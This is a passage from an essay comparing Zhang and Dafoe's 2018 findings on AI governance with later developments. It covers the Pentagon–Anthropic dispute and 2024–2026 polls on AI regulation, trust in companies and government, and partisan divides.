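- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The only detectable effect was that the article on risks reduced support for investment. Zhang and Dafoe describe the fall as slight in their summary but put it at "27%" in their main text. The figure most likely means 0.27 points on the answer scale, which would be consistent with a slight fall, rather than a quarter of the public changing its mind.

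Even the small effect is hard to interpret, because the Hawking article contained the same warning and had no detectable effect. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, or the appeal to humanity distracted readers from the danger. Respondents also didn't treat the two policies as alternatives, since the correlation between their answers was only −0.05. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages should explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. Since the experiment was about military AI in general, it is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

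If the public is hard to mobilize, Zhang's alternative is to mobilize the people who build the technology. Her best example is Google. After its engineers protested, the company gave up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to interpret drone video. In June 2018 it also promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2024 it awarded Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million. Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the new policy. The Brookings essay names him as a signer of a pledge calling for an international ban.

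For almost seven years, the engineers changed what Google was willing to do, though not what the military could buy. Their influence lasted only as long as Google's leaders thought the promise was worth keeping.

International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Zhang counted 26 countries in favor of a ban in 2019. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that provided for further consultations but did not ban the weapons. The main negotiations, in Geneva, proceed by consensus, so a single military power can hold them up, and they had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. US policy permits the weapons, but a 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review most such systems.

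The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 was a harder test of whether developers can set limits. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its objection to the weapons was narrower than the one in the researchers' pledge, because it argued that current AI was too unreliable for them but did not rule them out permanently. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic then went to court.

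Zhang was right that the makers of a key component can refuse to supply it for some uses. She says less about how a government can respond, such as by punishing the company or turning to a competitor. To keep the technology from the military, most of the leading developers would have to refuse, but they compete for the same contracts.

The public mostly sided with Anthropic. In the ITIF poll, taken two days before Trump's order, 53% said AI companies should be able to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said they must give the military full access. In the same poll, 47% considered penalizing the company government overreach, and 29% considered it necessary for national security. A March survey by ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow these uses. Negotiating limits or safeguards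 was the most popular answer, at 41%, while 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% would compel it to comply, and 31% weren't sure.

It is hard to tell from these results whether Zhang was right that researchers and executives had a better chance than the public of bringing about a ban or some regulation. So far neither group has won a ban. In 2026 a leading developer and a majority of the public wanted much the same limits, and the administration still rejected those limits.

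## How later polls compare on regulation and trust

The closest repeat of the careful-management question comes from Europe, where Zhang and Dafoe had found the question. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) is based on interviews with 26,415 people in the 27 EU countries in April and May 2024. Of those interviewed, 84% agreed that robots and AI "are technologies that require careful management", including 51% who totally agreed. In March 2017, 88% had agreed.

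Agreement fell because more people disagreed, not because more were unsure. The share who disagreed rose 5 points to 12%, and among people who gave an opinion, agreement fell from about 93% to about 88%. It fell in 20 of the 27 countries, by as much as 11 points in Cyprus, but rose 5 points in Finland, to 97%. One possible reason for the overall decline is that fewer Europeans feared for jobs, as the share who expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they create dropped 8 points to 66%. But Europeans hadn't simply become more positive about AI, since the share who called the technologies good for society also dropped, by 5 points to 63%.

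According to the Commission's press release on the result, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 84% think AI needs careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". However, the statement that respondents judged mentioned neither privacy nor transparency. HTN, a health technology news site, describes a newer EU-wide survey whose question offered an alternative to regulation, though an extreme one. In that survey, 80% favored careful regulation of AI and 15% favored development without restrictions.

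No American pollster appears to have repeated the careful-management question, or the questions about who people trust to manage AI, since 2018. Dreksler and colleagues, whose database holds about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, also noted a lack of tracking data. A newer project, the National AI Opinion Monitor, ran three waves of surveys between October 2024 and August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). The project covers both trust and regulation, but it started six years after Zhang and Dafoe's survey, so it has no data on the years in between.

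The closest recent American question comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults in which 91% thought it very or somewhat important that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems. Among those who gave an opinion, the share was about 93%, the same as for careful management in 2018. The match is probably a coincidence, since the wording and answer options differ, but the broad agreement that Zhang described seems to have lasted.

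### How many people want more regulation

Newer polls more often ask whether the government is doing enough. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report an October 2026 University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people from a nationally representative panel, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In mid-September, CNN and the polling firm SSRS found that 71% of 1,206 adults held this view, according to the Korean report *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (김, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found 65% in another 2026 survey.

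Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, asked instead whether people wanted more or less regulation of AI. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more and 12% wanted less.

| Poll | Date | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
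| USC | October 2026 | Government does too little | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| CNN/SSRS | September 2026 | Government does too little | 71% | 85% | 63% |
| Annenberg | 2026 | Government has done too little | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Navigator | October 2026 | Want more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |

The Center Square, a news service, had a firm survey 2,585 registered voters on June 1–4, 2026. In that poll, 45% said there was too little government regulation of AI, a much lower share than in other polls. Another 13% said there was too much and 23% said the amount was about right, which leaves 19% without an opinion. Excluding that group, "too little" rises to 56%. Timing may account for some of the remaining gap, since Quinnipiac and CNN polled after a summer of news about AI agents misbehaving.

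How a poll treats undecided people can change its headline result considerably. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 56% disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among people who expressed a view, 68% disapproved in both polls, even though overall disapproval was 11 points lower in the second.

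Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard/Harris poll from the autumn wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator asked people to pick the three regulators they trusted most, only 33% included a new federal agency. These results are compatible, because someone can support an agency and still trust three other regulators more. The word "bipartisan" may also have reassured people who distrust one of the parties.

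Repeated questions avoid most of these problems, and the few American ones on regulation suggest that support is rising. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which American support for regulating AI rose from 57% to 66% between 2020 and 2022. Navigator's 66% was 6 points higher than in December 2025. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on that change would be about 4 points, so the rise is probably real but could be small.

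### Whether tech companies still lead the government on trust

In 2018, about 42% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI, compared with 27% for the federal government. Two surveys from 2026 also compared companies and government, with opposite results.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults on February 17–23. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. On these figures, companies still had an 8-point lead in confidence. In the USC survey, though, 71% had no trust at all in big tech companies to act in society's best interest on data centers, compared with 59% for the national government, a 12-point lead for the government.

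Neither result is directly comparable with the 2018 figures. Pew's answer scale resembles the old one, but Pew asked about regulating AI for the government and about developing and using it for companies, while Zhang and Dafoe asked about the same task for every institution. Pew also asked whether the government could regulate "effectively", which adds competence, a part of trust that the 2018 question left out. That could lower the government's score a good deal, since 63% of Americans in a 2023 poll cited by Dreksler and colleagues believed government regulators lacked an adequate understanding of emerging technologies.

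The USC question has nearly the opposite strengths, since it asks about society's best interest, as Zhang and Dafoe did, and gives companies and government the same task. But that task concerns data centers, which many people see as a threat to their electricity bills or neighborhood, and which the companies themselves are building. "Big tech" may also sound worse than "tech companies". Names made a large difference in 2018, when respondents had half as much confidence in Facebook as in tech companies in general.

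The scale is another difficulty, because the USC percentages count only people who chose the lowest answer. In a hypothetical case, if another 15% trusted big tech only a little and another 27% trusted the government only a little, 86% would have little or no trust in each, and the government's 12-point lead would disappear.

These polls make it likely that companies have lost trust, but they don't establish that people now trust the government more than companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. According to Semafor, Bentley University and Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The Bentley-Gallup survey is the most useful evidence here because it runs over several years, and Gallup (2026) reports that this trust has declined. In the same series, 47% of adults under 30 said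 AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024.

Trust in the government seems to depend partly on who runs it. In a March 2025 survey (Pew Research Center, 2025), 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust. More Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%) had at least some trust. The title of a later Pew chart, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), implies that Republicans used to be more skeptical. Trump was also president when Zhang and Dafoe ran their survey, so their figure for the federal government may partly reflect opinion of his administration.

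The 2018 survey named no civilian agency, but Navigator's question about regulators included a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration. That option was chosen by 33% of people, compared with 21% for AI companies and 21% for an international organization, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. The most popular choice, at 48%, was independent experts from outside both government and the industry. Non-government scientific organizations had also scored fairly well in 2018. This preference leaves open who would enforce the experts' rules, since a panel of experts can't fine a company or stop a product unless a legislature gives it that power.

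Neither party has gained much from this distrust. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

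### Where the parties divide

Zhang's main lesson was that people who agree that AI should be carefully managed can still disagree about particular uses and rules. On the general question, the parties now differ only in degree. A majority of Republicans wants more regulation in all four polls in the table, though Democrats are between 13 and 24 points more likely to want it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 2026 fits this pattern, with about 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters in favor of stricter rules, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

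The AP-NORC poll allows a better test because it asked about several goals in one questionnaire. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered these two goals important, as well as promoting innovation. Democrats gave more weight than Republicans to minimizing environmental harm, while Republicans gave more weight to competing with countries such as China.

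Other polls show similar divisions. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centers, a wider gap than on stricter rules in general. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI rules or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

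That last result may exaggerate the disagreement, since Fox News offered only two options. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, Gallup asked about cooperation in developing AI and included working with a small group of allies as a middle option. Democrats were still much more likely than Republicans to prefer working with a larger group (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. The comparison is loose because the subject was slightly different, but it suggests that many Republicans who reject broad coordination would accept a narrower kind.

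Then there are specific rules on which the parties hardly differ. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) gives results from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules:

- 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch.
- 87% and 82% wanted Congress to address loss of control over AI.
- 84% and 83% thought companies shouldn't build a system until they can control it.
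- 72% of both parties wanted mandatory safety tests before release.

The totals may overstate support, because of the sponsor's views and because none of these proposals mentions a cost. But friendly wording would tend to raise support in both parties, so it would not necessarily close the gap between them.

This partly contradicts Zhang. Agreement doesn't break down just because a question is more specific, since an off switch is much more specific than "stricter rules". People divide mostly on issues the parties were already arguing about before AI, such as the environment and how far to cooperate with other countries. Zhang's social media case fits that explanation well, because complaints of political bias also had a history of party conflict. Safety testing had little such history in 2026, though that could change if a president or a party made it a campaign issue.

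### How firm the support is

Some newer polls mention a possible drawback of regulation, which the careful-management question did not do. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% supported this while 9% opposed it. On the pace of development, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% thought they should slow down.

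Many Americans find the possibility of losing to China harder to accept. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but even on those terms more of them wanted it than opposed it. The AP-NORC results are consistent with this, as slightly less than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important.

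None of these polls is a survey experiment. Every respondent heard about the cost, so there is no way to tell how many would have supported the rule without it. A proper test would ask one random group a plain question about safety standards and ask other random groups the same question with a cost attached, such as slower medical research, higher prices or a Chinese lead. Quinnipiac found 91% support for guardrails and 86% for standards that slow development, but the two questions differ in more than the cost, so the five-point gap doesn't isolate its effect. A slowdown is also a vague cost, and people who already think AI is moving too fast may count it as a benefit.

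How much voters care about AI is another sign of how firm their opinions are, and the polling on this has changed quickly. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. Only 7% picked AI in December 2025, but 11% did in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested during the year. AI had drawn level with crime and taxes but was still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

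Other ways of asking make AI look much more or much less important. In the CNN poll, 64% of registered voters said AI and data centers would be a very important factor in the midterm elections. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, even though the group had reason to hope for a better result.

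Far more people worry about AI than consider it their top priority. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). A legislator who ignores those voters on AI may still keep their support if the cost of living matters more to them. This weakens the link between opinion and policy that Zhang's forecasts depend on, although the link will strengthen if AI keeps rising up Navigator's list.
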